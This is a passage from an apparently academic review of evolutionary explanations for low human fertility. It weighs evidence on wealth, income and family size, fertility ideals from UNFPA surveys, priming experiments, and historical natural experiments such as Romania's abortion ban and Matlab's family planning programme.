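Differences in generation length can also mislead researchers. Cohort members whose parents had non-manual jobs had their first child at 27.2 on average, against 25.8 for the rest, and their descendants also started having children later. By 2009, cohort members from poorer homes had more great-grandchildren, although the two groups had similar numbers of grandchildren for any given number of children. Someone who counted only great-grandchildren would conclude that growing up in a poorer home increased fitness, when those families had mostly just had children earlier.

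Whether having children earlier leaves more descendants in the long run depends on whether the population is growing. If two lines each start with 100 people, one with generations of 26 years and the other with generations of 28, then after 364 years the first will have gone through 14 generations and the second 13.

| Change in numbers per generation | Line with 26-year generations | Line with 28-year generations |
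|---|---|---|
| Grows by 15% | 708 | 615 |
| Shrinks by 15% | 10 | 12 |

In a shrinking population, a family line with shorter generations dies out sooner. Having children late therefore reduces fitness less where fertility is below replacement level than it did in the past, but only if people who delay end up with as many children as those who start earlier.

The estimates also leave out help given to relatives, such as a childless aunt's support for her nieces. But for such help to make having fewer children adaptive, it would have to lead to more nieces and nephews or more descendants for them, and better schooling did not have that effect among the cohort's own descendants.

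The conclusion depends heavily on one Swedish cohort. The Albuquerque and Mueller studies support it but follow fewer generations. Goodman and colleagues call for replication elsewhere, and they expect family size to matter more for children's schooling and income in countries with more inequality and a weaker welfare state. It is unknown whether family size would also matter more for the number of grandchildren in those countries.

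The cohort is also old, with most members having their first children in the 1940s and 1950s. The Finns in Bolund and Lummaa's sample must have had all their children by the mid-1960s, because the records end in 2011 and could not otherwise have followed them for long enough. Most of these people became parents before the contraceptive pill, and all did so long before fertility fell to the levels now found in Taiwan and South Korea. A third child may burden the first two more there than in postwar Uppsala. But for three children to produce fewer grandchildren than two, the three would have to average less than two-thirds as many children each as the two would have had.

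## Whether wealth and status still go with more children

People with more children generally have more descendants in later generations, so researchers can count children to test whether wealth and status still serve fitness. Mismatch theories imply that wealth and status used to help people reproduce and now help less or not at all. If richer people still have more children, the desire for wealth may still serve fitness to some extent.

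### Vining's problem and Pérusse's reply

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining challenged what he called the fundamental postulate of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. The postulate is that individuals use favourable circumstances to increase their genetic share of the next generation. Vining reviewed evidence that people in modern urban societies with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and he pointed out that sociobiologists mostly cited those generations. Stulp and Barrett write in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations* (2016) that critics have often used the absence of a link between wealth and fertility to question whether evolution can explain human behaviour at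 all.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied with data on French-Canadian men, whose status was unrelated to how many children they had. He then estimated their "potential fertility" from how often they had sex, and status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that status still gives men sexual access, as it does in many traditional societies, but that contraception and monogamy stop this from producing more births.

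There are several reasons to doubt the 62%. It is the highest of his estimates, and it depends on men's own reports of how often they have sex, so it would be inflated if high-status men exaggerated more than others. Rosemary Hopcroft, a sociologist who later studied the same question in the United States, listed his study among those that used convenience or snowball samples, although he described his sample as representative.

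Estimating births from sexual activity also requires a model. If each encounter has a 2% chance of leading to a birth, a man who has sex 50 times a year with one partner has a 64% chance of fathering a child. Doubling the frequency raises this only to 87%, but if he had sex 50 times with each of two partners, he would father 1.3 children on average. An estimate of potential fertility therefore depends heavily on how accurately men report their number of partners.

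Even a perfect estimate would not show how many children these men would have had without contraception, because some of their partners would probably have refused sex that risked a pregnancy. Pérusse's result fits the idea that people pursue sex and status as proxies for reproduction. But neither that result nor the availability of contraception explains why the married couples who could best afford more children didn't want them and chose to use contraception after the second child.

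### Men's income

Vining and Pérusse may both have missed a link between wealth and births that still existed. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, identify two problems with studies that found no relationship or a negative one. Some, including Vining's, counted the children of people who were still young enough to have more, which underestimates how many children late starters will eventually have. Many also ranked people by occupational prestige, which combines income with education. Income and education could have opposite effects on births, because education takes up years when people might have children, and educated parents expect to pay for more schooling.

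Hopcroft separated education from income in a 2006 study of a national American sample. More educated men and women had fewer children, but men with higher incomes had more. Nettle and Pollet did the same for Britain, using a survey that has followed people born there in one week of March 1958. They compared take-home pay with number of children at age 46, when almost everyone has finished having children. At all three levels of education, men with higher pay had more children and women with higher pay had fewer.

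Nettle and Pollet then compared the strength of the relationship across societies. They measured it by the selection gradient, which here is how many standard deviations men's number of children rises when their wealth rises by one standard deviation.

| Men studied | Measure of wealth | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Sweden and the United States today | Income | 0.13 |
| Three historical farming populations of European descent | Wealth or a related measure | 0.24 |
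| Kipsigis farmers and Mukogodo herders in Kenya | Wealth or a related measure | 0.63 |
| Three hunter-gatherer populations | Hunting ability | 0.30 |

On these figures, the link has weakened but not disappeared. The comparison is rough because owning cattle is not the same as earning a salary, and some samples had only a few dozen men. Rich men in Kenya can also marry several wives, which raises the Kenyan figures, so the contrast with Britain partly reflects marriage customs. The British gradient was 0.10, so income accounted for only about 1% of the variation in men's number of children.

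### Poor men without children

British men with higher incomes had more children entirely because fewer of them were childless. Among fathers, income had no clear effect on the number of children. Nettle and Pollet's estimates imply that a man with twice another man's income had 44% lower odds of being childless, while a woman with twice another woman's income had 77% higher odds. Richer men were much more likely to have married, but no more likely to have married more than once. Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber had already found that childlessness explained the same relationship among Swedish men, and argued that men with low incomes have difficulty attracting a wife.

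If richer men are less likely to be childless, they can average more children than poorer men even when richer fathers don't have larger families than poorer fathers. Suppose fathers average 2.2 children at every income, but 30% of the poorest men and 10% of the richest never become fathers. The poorest men then average 1.54 children and the richest 1.98.

Income at 46 could also be a result of fatherhood, if men work longer hours to support their children. Intelligence tests taken by military conscripts avoid this problem because men take them at 17–20. Kolk and Barclay, in *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, linked these test scores to birth registers for 779,146 men born between 1951 and 1967. When they compared brothers, men in the lowest category of scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an average score, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more. As in Britain,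 the groups differed most in whether they had a first child.

Very few of these men can have been fathers when they took the test, so having children is unlikely to have affected their scores. The registers also identify the father for over 99% of births, whereas men in surveys tend to leave out children from earlier relationships. But the test doesn't measure wealth or status. Poor health may explain why the lowest scorers had so few children, since it is associated with low scores and can make it harder to find a partner or conceive.

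Kolk and Barclay suggest that poor men's low fertility may reflect an unfulfilled wish to be a parent. If these men are childless because nobody will marry them, their low fertility is not evidence of a motive that turns people away from children. Status still seems to help men find a partner, as it probably did in the past. But the tendency for richer men to have more children once they have a family has largely disappeared, at least in the British and Swedish data.

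### Women's earnings and what people own

Women's earnings are harder to interpret because having children can lower them, as mothers often cut their hours or leave work. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016) examined this in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, using an American survey that followed people born in 1957–1964 for over thirty years. They measured both income and net worth (assets minus debts) and analysed white, black and Hispanic men and women separately.

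Women with higher incomes had fewer surviving children in all three groups. But when Stulp and colleagues looked at what happened before each birth, white women's income predicted fewer births mainly when it was measured in the year before the interview, which could include pregnancy or unpaid leave. Their income two or three years earlier usually made no difference. White women with a higher net worth were more likely to have a first and a second child. These results suggest that much of the negative relationship arises because having children reduces women's earnings, although the survey lacked good data on their partners' incomes.

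White and Hispanic men with higher incomes had more surviving children, as in Hopcroft's work. Among black men, income was not consistently related to number of children, but those with a higher net worth had more. A single figure for "the effect of wealth" in the United States would leave out these differences and would depend on when researchers measured income. In a 2014 study of the same survey, Hopcroft used income in 2010, when the respondents were 45–53 and had already had nearly all their children. Stulp and colleagues found that income and net worth were most strongly related to family size when people were 25–35.

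The relationship also depends on a country's policies. In Sweden, parents on leave receive benefits tied to their previous earnings, and Stulp and colleagues cite studies there in which women with higher incomes were more likely to become mothers. In 2018 Martin Kolk reported that higher income went with more children among Swedish men and, in younger generations, among women too. If the relationship can change direction within a few decades, its direction at any one time is weak evidence about evolved motives, which can't have changed so quickly.

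### When richer groups have fewer children

Richer people can have more children than their neighbours even where richer groups have fewer children than poorer groups. The numbers in this table are invented, and the four kinds of family are equally common in this example.

| Group | Poorer families | Richer families | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming families | Income 2, four children | Income 4, five children | Income 3, 4.5 children |
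| City families | Income 6, two children | Income 8, three children | Income 7, 2.5 children |

Within each group, each extra unit of income goes with half a child more. But a researcher who fitted one line to all the families would find 0.3 fewer children per extra unit, because city families have higher incomes and also have fewer children for some other reason, such as the cost of educating a child in the city.

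*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* (Hackman and Hruschka, 2020) cites research on Mongolia by Alexandra Alvergne and Virpi Lummaa, in which people with more resources had fewer children across the urban and rural population as a whole but more children within each subgroup. The American survey has a similar pattern. White men and women had the highest incomes and net worth and the fewest children, but among white men, those with higher incomes had more children.

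The slope within groups suggests what families do with more money when their circumstances are otherwise similar, while the overall slope describes who is having more children in the population. If a farming family that would have had five children gets rich enough to move to the city and has three instead, wealth has reduced its fertility, but an analysis within groups would miss this. Selection also acts on differences in reproduction whatever their cause, including schooling and place of residence. Vining's claim was about the population as a whole, so a positive slope among people with the same education does not refute it. Nettle and Pollet's result for men challenges it more directly, because the slope was positive both before and after they divided men by education.

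### Polish villages

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015), in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, studied a rural area of Poland where farming and wage work exist side by side. They interviewed 1,995 women in 2009–2010, nearly all from 21 villages and a town. Fertility there was falling but still high for Europe, with completed families averaging 3.81 children.

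They distinguished two kinds of wealth and two kinds of status. Farming wealth included land, cows and tractors, while non-farming wealth included cars, computers and income. One measure of status was educational capital, based mainly on the schooling of a woman and her parents and on whether her parents had done paid work. The other was the household's involvement in the labour market. The table gives the average difference in births for a woman one standard deviation above others in her community on each measure.

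| Measure | Difference in births |
|---|---|
| Farming wealth | 5% more |
| Non-farming wealth | 3% more |
| Educational capital | 7% fewer |
| Involvement in the labour market | 5% fewer |

The average association between non-farming wealth and number of children is uncertain and could be zero, but its direction depended on women's educational capital. Even within one village, women with more non-farming wealth had more children if they had little educational capital and fewer if they had a lot. This contrast was strongest in communities where many people still farmed.

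The best-educated women stopped having children sooner than others but did not start later, so they limited births after becoming mothers. They also had no more non-farming wealth than less educated women, which fits poorly with the idea that couples have small families to gain a material advantage, at least within a generation. Colleran and colleagues think changing preferences are a better explanation. In earlier work in the same communities, they found that less educated women also came to want small families once enough educated women lived nearby.

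### Sixty-four countries

Hackman and Hruschka looked for the same contrast among 562,324 women aged 40–50 in 64 low- and middle-income countries. Surveys in these countries usually measure wealth by possessions such as televisions, cars and concrete walls. People mostly buy these with wages, so a high wealth score may mean that a family has more resources or better access to jobs where schooling raises wages. In investment theories such as Kaplan's, more resources should increase births, while better returns to schooling should reduce them.

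The surveys do not directly record economic capacity or market opportunity, so Hackman and Hruschka estimated each separately. They inferred economic capacity from what market possessions have in common with land and livestock, and market opportunity from what the same possessions have in common with education. They then compared each woman with others in her sampling cluster, a small area of neighbouring households.

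| Women compared | One standard deviation more economic capacity | One standard deviation more market opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 more children | 0.53 fewer children |
| Rural | 0.17 more | 0.39 fewer |
| Urban | 0.17 more | 0.76 fewer |

Market opportunity had a negative effect on fertility in 99% of the surveys. Economic capacity had a positive effect in 87% and no clear effect in the rest. A woman one standard deviation above her neighbours in both would have about 0.4 fewer children, which could explain why wealth so often appears to reduce fertility.

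The data only partly justify the names of these quantities. Market opportunity mostly reflects education, which may also change what women want, whom they know and how well they can avoid pregnancy. Economic capacity mostly reflects land and livestock, and families with land may have more children partly because children are useful on a farm. Hackman and Hruschka also acknowledge that two indicators for each quantity are too few for stable estimates. The results fit Kaplan's theory only slightly better than they fit Becker's economic model or cultural explanations that stress education. Studies of lottery wins and other windfalls better isolate the effect of money.

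### Low fertility at every level of wealth

Vining's claim was too general. In several rich countries, men with higher incomes have more children than other men, and some of the negative relationship between income and number of children among women arises because motherhood reduces earnings. Education still tends to go with smaller families, although Fieder and Huber found the opposite for Swedish men. Money is therefore a weaker proxy for reproduction in these countries than it was in many earlier societies, though still a positive one for men.

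But a positive gradient doesn't show that people are maximising fitness, because it only compares them with one another. The British men averaged about 1.7 children. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 children, a gradient of 0.10 implies that men two standard deviations above the average income had only about 1.9 children on average.

The same difference in number of children between rich and poor can occur at any level of fertility. In one population the poor might have six children and the rich seven, and in another the poor might have one and the rich two. Everyone in the second population may be having far fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

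To show that rich people have close to the number of children that maximizes their descendants, researchers would need evidence that another child would leave them with fewer descendants. The Uppsala study found no such reduction at any family size. Wealthier Americans also don't simply have as many children as they can afford. Stulp and colleagues found about twice as many two-child families among white Americans as random births at the same average rate would produce. White men and women with a higher net worth were more likely to have a first and a second child, but less likely to have a third.

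## What people say they want and what experiments on motives show

The large number of two-child families among white Americans suggests that couples were aiming for two. Stulp and colleagues also found fewer people with one child or none than random births at the same average rate would produce. They take the pattern as a sign of a social norm. Birth counts alone can't confirm that couples wanted two children, because a couple may have two when they wanted four.

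### The two-child ideal

When researchers ask people how many children they would ideally have, the most common answer in most of the world is two. *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), a report by the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), found this in all 14 countries it covered, from South Korea to Nigeria. In a larger survey of young adults the following year, two was the most common ideal in five of seven regional groups. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) adds that larger ideals were more common in the two groups that cover sub-Saharan Africa, and that men's ideals were larger than women's on average.

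In some populations, people want fewer than two children on average. *Fertility in China* cites a review of surveys from 2000–2010 in which the average desired number was 1.50 across 63 urban studies and 1.82 across 52 rural ones. The government still limited births in those years, so some people may have given the answer they thought officials wanted. *Desired Numbers of Children, Fertility Preferences and Related Factors* reports an average of about 1.91 among Iranian couples at pre-marriage counselling.

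In the Uppsala cohort, people with four children had more descendants than people with two. If that holds more widely, a couple who want two children and have two are having fewer than would maximise their fitness, and only their own wishes have stopped them from having more. The desire for few children is therefore direct evidence that preferences and fitness have diverged.

When people have fewer children than they want, their stated preference explains at most part of their shortfall from the number that would serve their fitness best. Suppose that number is four for a woman who wants three but has one because she never found a suitable partner. She has three fewer children than the optimum, and her stated preference accounts for only one of those three. Another motive may have contributed if, for example, she delayed looking for a partner because she wanted a career, but a survey that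 records only her ideal and actual number of children can't show whether it did.

### Intentions and births in Europe and the United States

In a 2019 study of 19 European countries and the United States, Eva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer compared the average number of children that women born in the early 1970s intended to have at age 20–24 with the average they had by about 40. In every country, the women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more of them were childless than had intended to be. The gap in childlessness was widest in southern Europe and the German-speaking countries. In most countries, the gap in number of children was largest among highly educated women.

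This comparison uses averages for a whole generation rather than following each woman, so it can't separate women who met an obstacle from women who changed their minds. A woman who wanted three children at 22 but only one at 35 adds to the measured gap, although she should be counted among people who want few children. Kaplan and colleagues explain below-replacement fertility by proposing that couples aim for about two children but start too late. This fits the gap well and would also explain why the gap is largest among women who spent the longest in education.

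### The UNFPA survey

For the 2025 report, UNFPA and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 14,256 adults online in November and December 2024, in countries that contain more than a third of the world's people. The table compares what adults of reproductive age expected with what people aged 50 and over said had happened.

| Number of children compared with ideal | Expected, reproductive age | Reported, aged 50 and over |
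|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| The same | 37% | 38% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Did not know or say | 45% | 19% |

According to a UNFPA press release (2025), 40% of people over 50 did not have the number of children they wanted. That figure seems to combine those who had too few with those who had too many. In this age group, more than twice as many people had too few as had too many, but most of those who answered did not report having too few.

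UNFPA also asked what had led people, or was likely to lead them, to have fewer children than they initially desired. About 10,000 people who had or wanted children could choose any of 14 reasons. The table lists some of the countries from lowest to highest fertility.

| Country | Money | Insecure work | Housing | No suitable partner | Came to want fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 58% | 26% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
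| Germany | 25% | 10% | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Sweden | 19% | 5% | 6% | 17% | 4% |
| United States | 38% | 17% | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| South Africa | 53% | 33% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 16% | 14% | 9% | 17% |
| Average of all 14 | 39% | 21% | 19% | 14% | 13% |

UNFPA concludes that economic barriers are by far the most important. People do mention them most, but they explain differences between countries poorly. South Africans were more than twice as likely as Germans or Swedes to mention money, yet South Africa has higher fertility than either country. Respondents could also name obstacles even if they did not expect to have too few children, which helps explain why 39% mentioned money when only 11% of adults of reproductive age expected a shortfall.

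Whether parents say they can't afford another child also depends on what they think a child needs. German parents are far richer than the Finnish parents of the 1880s who averaged more than five births. When German parents say they lack the money for a third child, they presumably mean that they can't afford to raise three in the way they consider proper. Economists would attribute the decision not to have a third child to the cost of raising one, while Kaplan would attribute it to an evolved motive to invest in each child. The survey answer is compatible with both explanations.

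The number of children people call ideal seems to depend on their circumstances. When UNFPA asked what might lead people to have more children than they ideally wanted, the most common answer, at 21%, was an improvement in their economic conditions. More money should not lead people to exceed an ideal they chose without constraints, so some people apparently give an ideal that already allows for what they can afford.

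The samples limit how far the results generalise. In Indonesia, Morocco, Nigeria and Thailand they represent only internet users, and in Morocco only married people took part. UNFPA did not analyse parents and childless people separately because too many respondents did not say how many children they had.

The later survey covered 108,926 people aged 18–39 in 73 countries. Its results are not nationally representative because all respondents were internet users (UNFPA, *Lives, Choices and Futures*, 2026). Among respondents who were childless at 35–39, 79% of men and 72% of women wanted to become parents (UNFPA, *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting*, 2026). Most childlessness at that age is therefore weak evidence of a motive to avoid having children, though many of these people may still want only one or two.

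### Wanting a child and wanting to look after one

Many childless people want children, which raises the question of whether selection produced a desire for children as such, or only a sex drive and a tendency to care for babies once they arrive. Mace allows for a broader set of predispositions, including ones to have sex and to have children, with culture guiding how people satisfy them.

In *The Limits to Low Fertility* (2000), the demographer Caroline Foster argued that people have an evolved disposition to nurture rather than a drive to have children. In her view, people can notice this disposition, foresee that a baby would satisfy it and so come to want one. She thought the need to nurture, together with social pressure, would ensure that most women wanted at least one child. She concluded that fertility had probably already fallen about as low as it could go.

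Fertility has since fallen much further, to 0.695 children per woman in Taiwan. If women there had children at that rate throughout their lives, at least 30% would have none. This refutes Foster's conclusion about the limit but not necessarily her claim about motives, because women may want a child and not have one. The answers of childless people in their late thirties suggest that this is common.

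Her argument also explains why people might stop at two. One or two children can fully occupy a parent who wants to nurture, and a third may add little satisfaction. Someone who wanted descendants would not have this reason to stop. The shortage of childless people and only children in the American survey fits a desire to nurture, but a two-child norm would also produce it.

Research on "baby fever" offers more direct evidence of a wish for a baby. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch analysed women's written accounts of a strong longing for a baby, which some described as physical and sudden. In a 2012 study of Americans, Gary and Sandra Brase found that the desire for a baby depended on three separate things: how much people enjoyed contact with babies, how much crying and mess put them off, and what they thought they would have to give up. The first two are reactions to actual babies,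 as expected if the desire grew out of a disposition to nurture. If so, people with fewer young relatives around them would have fewer occasions to feel it.

Eight in ten respondents in UNFPA's 2026 survey rated the joy and happiness that children bring as an important reason for having them, a larger share than for any other reason. *Individual differences in relative fertility costs and fertility benefits* reports that expected joy in parenting also explained the most variation in how much people in China wanted a second child. The next most important benefit was that siblings could look after each other. Parents who have a second child for this reason are acting partly out of care for the first, so concern for an existing child can lead to another birth as well as prevent one.

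The desire to have a child seems real and common, and a small number of children seems to satisfy it. This evidence counts against the view that people want only sex and that children were always a by-product, but it doesn't show that the desire is innate. Women who grow up expecting to be mothers could feel it strongly without any evolved mechanism specific to babies.

### Reminders of death

Priming experiments can test what causes people to want more or fewer children, which surveys can't do. Researchers have some participants read about a threat, for example, and then compare their answers with those of a control group. If evolved motives respond to the danger of dying, a reminder of death might change how many children people want or how soon they want them.

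Two theories predict, for different reasons, that reminders of death affect people's interest in having children. Terror management theory holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by connecting themselves to something that will outlast them. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* describes offspring as one source of this "symbolic immortality". Life-history theory predicts that people who see signs of high mortality will reproduce sooner or have more children, because waiting is risky.

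Arnaud Wisman and Jamie Goldenberg tested the first theory in a 2005 series of experiments. Men wanted more children after thinking about their own death, but women did so only if they had first read that motherhood was compatible with a career. Paul Mathews and Rebecca Sear later found a similar effect in men, but not in women, in an internet experiment.

Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues tested the life-history prediction in 2011 by having students read a news story about increasing violence. Those who had grown up in poorer homes then wanted children sooner, while those from richer homes wanted them later. The theory can explain both responses, since having children sooner helps people who can't reduce a danger and preparing first may help those who can, but this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

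There are also wider doubts about the method. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of failed replications of the effects of death reminders. In another project, Many Labs 4, about twenty laboratories failed to reproduce one of the best-known effects, in which thinking about death makes Americans defend their country more strongly. That outcome doesn't involve children, so the failure doesn't directly refute the fertility experiments. The effect in men has appeared in more than one study, but it still needs a large pre-registered test before it can be considered strong evidence.

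The COVID-19 pandemic gave people a real cue of mortality instead of an artificial one. For *Extrinsic and Existential Mortality Risk in Reproductive Decision-Making*, Gordon (2021) surveyed 297 British adults aged 18–35 in August 2020. Their ideal number of children averaged 2.1, but it was about 0.4 higher among the 49 who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 or gone to hospital with it than among the others.

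The result is fragile. Gordon was testing three outcomes, so he had set a threshold of *p* < 0.017. The model with all his predictors gave *p* = 0.02, which misses it, and a simpler model that he had not planned in advance gave *p* = 0.016, which just meets it. This was also not an experiment, and people with large families are more likely both to know a victim and to want many children. Knowing a victim was unrelated to the other two outcomes: the age at which childless people wanted to start a family, and whether people said the pandemic had changed their desire for a child, which is the most direct of the three questions.

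The evidence is stronger for child deaths. The review *Traditional supports and contemporary disrupters of high fertility desires in sub-Saharan Africa* found 44 studies in which high infant and child mortality was associated with a desire for more children. War had mixed effects. Some people wanted to replace the children they had lost, while others did not want to bring more into such a dangerous world. The effect of child deaths could reflect an evolved response to danger, but it could equally be the deliberate insurance economists describe.

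### Crowding and competition for status

Some researchers think crowding reduces fertility because people treat it as a sign of competition. Oliver Sng and colleagues tested this in 2017 by leading some participants to think population density was high. American adults recruited online then preferred to invest in fewer children, while students preferred to invest in fewer romantic partners.

*Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* examined actual density in 23 countries. Fertility was lower in denser places, but less so for people with higher incomes, and income made more difference for men. This fits the idea that people with more resources worry less about competition, but it fits an explanation based on housing equally well, since homes cost more in dense places and richer people can afford larger ones.

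Jose Yong, Norman Li and colleagues have proposed that an evolutionary mismatch involving status explains low fertility. In a small group, someone who gained status was likely to find a better partner and raise children with more support, so seeking status before having children could increase fitness. People now compare themselves with far more rivals, including strangers whose successes they see online, and may never feel that they have enough status.

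Suppose that people feel ready for children only when no more than five others in their comparison group rank above them. They would need to be in the top 20% of a group of 30, but in the top 0.2% of a group of 3,000. Almost nobody in the larger group will feel ready, even though the rule and everyone's income have stayed the same.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* makes the related prediction that people's fertility intentions depend on how they are exposed to social evaluation and comparison, not just on objective constraints such as income and housing. This exposure could serve as a measure of competitive pressure that is independent of family size, which mismatch models have lacked. Researchers could compare people with the same income and rent who see different amounts of other people's success. If their intentions don't differ, that would be evidence against the explanation.

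An experiment by Li and colleagues in Singapore, published in 2015, comes closest to testing it. They used images and descriptions of luxury to make some participants more materialistic. In their analysis, materialistic people had more negative attitudes to marriage, people with those attitudes felt less positive about children, and people who felt less positive about children wanted fewer of them. The experiment manipulated only materialism. The later links are correlations, so people who already disliked the idea of children might also have liked marriage less. The experiment also dealt with a taste for luxury, which is not quite the same as anxiety about rank.

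### From an answer to a birth

Even a reliable priming effect would show only that a cue can change people's answers for a few minutes. Families take years to form and usually depend on two people's wishes. To explain a fall from five births to two, a cue would have to keep acting throughout people's childbearing years and change what they do about sex, contraception and marriage. None of these experiments followed participants to see whether they had children.

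The family size people call ideal also follows local norms. Someone who says "two" may be reporting a private wish or what a normal family looks like where they live, and parents may raise their ideal to avoid calling an existing child unwanted. It is therefore hard to tell from these answers whether a preference for a few well-provided children evolved or was learned from neighbours.

Women's wishes may also have had less effect on family size when families were large. UNFPA's 2025 report describes three generations of women in a family in Bihar, India. Saraswati Devi had five sons and says she would have stopped sooner if her mother-in-law had let her. Her daughter-in-law Anita wanted one or two children but had six, because her husband and mother-in-law wanted more, especially a son. Anita's daughter Pooja has agreed with her husband to have two. Anita and Pooja wanted about the same number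 of children, though one family can't show how common this was. Where it was common, births could fall a long way without any change in what women wanted, once they had more say.

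## Historical shocks and field studies that separate the causes

Schools, clinics, wage work and new ideas about family life often reached a district within a few decades of one another, so any of them could have caused a fall in births there. Researchers can separate the causes with a natural experiment, in which one cause changes suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how many children people want, while the others stay roughly the same. A lottery, for example, makes some people richer without giving them more schooling. Without a natural experiment, researchers can still interview people in one population and see which explanation best predicts who has few children.

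### Contraception

Fertility in England and Wales had fallen to about 1.7 children per woman by 1933, well below replacement level and a quarter of a century before the pill. Couples relied mostly on withdrawal and abstinence, and some used condoms, caps or illegal abortion. The historian Kate Fisher interviewed elderly British people who had married between the wars, and many had used withdrawal even though they knew about other methods.

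This is a serious problem for the simplest mismatch account, in which people evolved a desire for sex and technology later let them have sex without having children, because these couples gave up some sexual pleasure to avoid a birth. Better contraception could still have a large effect once couples want fewer children, since it makes that wish easier to act on.

Romanians suddenly lost their main form of birth control in late 1966, when the government banned most abortions. The total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, but by the early 1980s it was close to two again, even though the ban was still in force. The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches estimated that women who spent most of their reproductive years under the ban had about half a child more than they otherwise would have. Most couples evidently found other ways to keep their families small.

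In 1977, an intensive family planning programme began in about half the villages of Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. The other half had only the ordinary government service. *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh* gives total fertility rates for both groups of villages.

| Year | Programme villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 2005 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

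Fertility averaged about 16% lower in the programme villages than in the comparison villages for two decades. The economist T. Paul Schultz found that the programme's social benefits did not seem to fade over that period, and Van Ginneken and Razzaque (2003), in *Supply and demand factors in the fertility decline in Matlab, Bangladesh*, concluded that the programme alone contributed substantially to the decline. But by 2005 fertility in the comparison villages had fallen by 4.1 births per woman and caught up. The programme seems to have made fertility fall sooner without much changing the level it eventually reached. The comparison villages also had some access to contraceptives, so the experiment measures the effect of a very good service compared with an ordinary one.

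*Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* attributes the national decline largely to family planning, and notes that contraceptive use rose from 5% in 1975 to 52% in 2017–18. That rise is weak evidence about the cause, because most couples limit births through contraception, and its use would have increased whatever made them want fewer.

Early users of contraception often don't have small families. Kramer, Hackman and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, followed the fertility of Maya women across 90 years and found that contraception had little effect on family size at first. Snopkowski, Towner and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways from Education to Fertility Decline*, found that women in Matlab who had used contraceptives had more births than women who had not. This is probably because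 women turned to contraception once they already had as many children as they wanted.

The pill did speed up later declines. Martha Bailey compared American states whose nineteenth-century obscenity laws happened to ban the sale of contraceptives with states whose laws did not. She estimated that the pill accounted for as much as 40% of the fall in births to married women between 1955 and 1965. De Silva and Tenreyro argue that population policies were probably central to the fall in fertility in developing countries in recent decades. Many of these policies combined free contraceptives with posters and radio programmes promoting small families, so their success does not show whether the supplies or the message mattered more.

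### Changes in norms

In 1877 a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on contraception. The trial led respectable newspapers to discuss family limitation, and sales of the pamphlet rose from less than about a thousand a year to more than a hundred thousand. Births in Britain began to fall at about the same time, but wages, schooling and child mortality were also changing, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the trial caused the fall.

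*Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, by Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon, compares households of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa with their neighbours of other origins. From about 1877, as fertility in Britain was also falling, fertility in the British-origin households fell relative to that of their neighbours, although both groups faced similar wages, schools and diseases. British emigrants read British news and wrote to relatives at home, so ideas from Britain could reach them quickly.

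This is strong evidence that something cultural spread, and it makes a purely local economic cause hard to defend. Grafen's suggestion that English parents were responding to a shrinking demand for unskilled labour doesn't explain why fertility changed at the same time among British families in Ontario. The study is less clear about what spread, because the trial publicised both contraceptive methods and the idea that decent people might use them. Couples didn't need a pamphlet to practise withdrawal, so the change in respectability was probably more important. The trial also doesn't explain why so many couples were ready to act on what they heard.

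In France, births fell before there was much industry or mass schooling. Guillaume Blanc attributes this to a loss of religious belief in the eighteenth century, since the Catholic Church condemned withdrawal. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, he found that fertility fell earlier in places that had turned away from the Church. He also found that among people who lived in the same place, and so faced the same local economy, those whose parents came from more secular regions tended to have fewer children, as one would expect if families passed on the attitude.

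French couples also had a new material reason to limit births. In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among their children, which was already the custom in some regions but not in others. Victor Gay, Paula Gobbi and Marc Goñi compared women who were still of childbearing age in 1793 with women who were already too old, in both kinds of region. They estimate that where the reform changed the custom, it reduced completed family size by half a child to one child. The result supports Mace's suggestion that large families were easier to manage when one heir took the farm. The reform can't explain the whole French decline, which had begun a few decades earlier.

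The French parents could have been protecting their descendants' prospects, their family's standing or simply the farm. All three motives would lead to fewer births under equal division. The reform is good evidence that parents give up births to keep property together, but it doesn't show whether the choice was adaptive.

Television gives a cleaner test of copying, because a character in a serial has no effect on the price of schooling. Brazil's fertility fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000 without a government campaign for small families. For most of that period, the Globo network broadcast very popular evening serials in which nearly all the leading women had one child or none. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared areas that Globo's signal reached in different years. After the signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year dropped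 by about half a percentage point, or 5%. The drop was larger among poorer women and those in the middle or late childbearing years, which suggests that viewers stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

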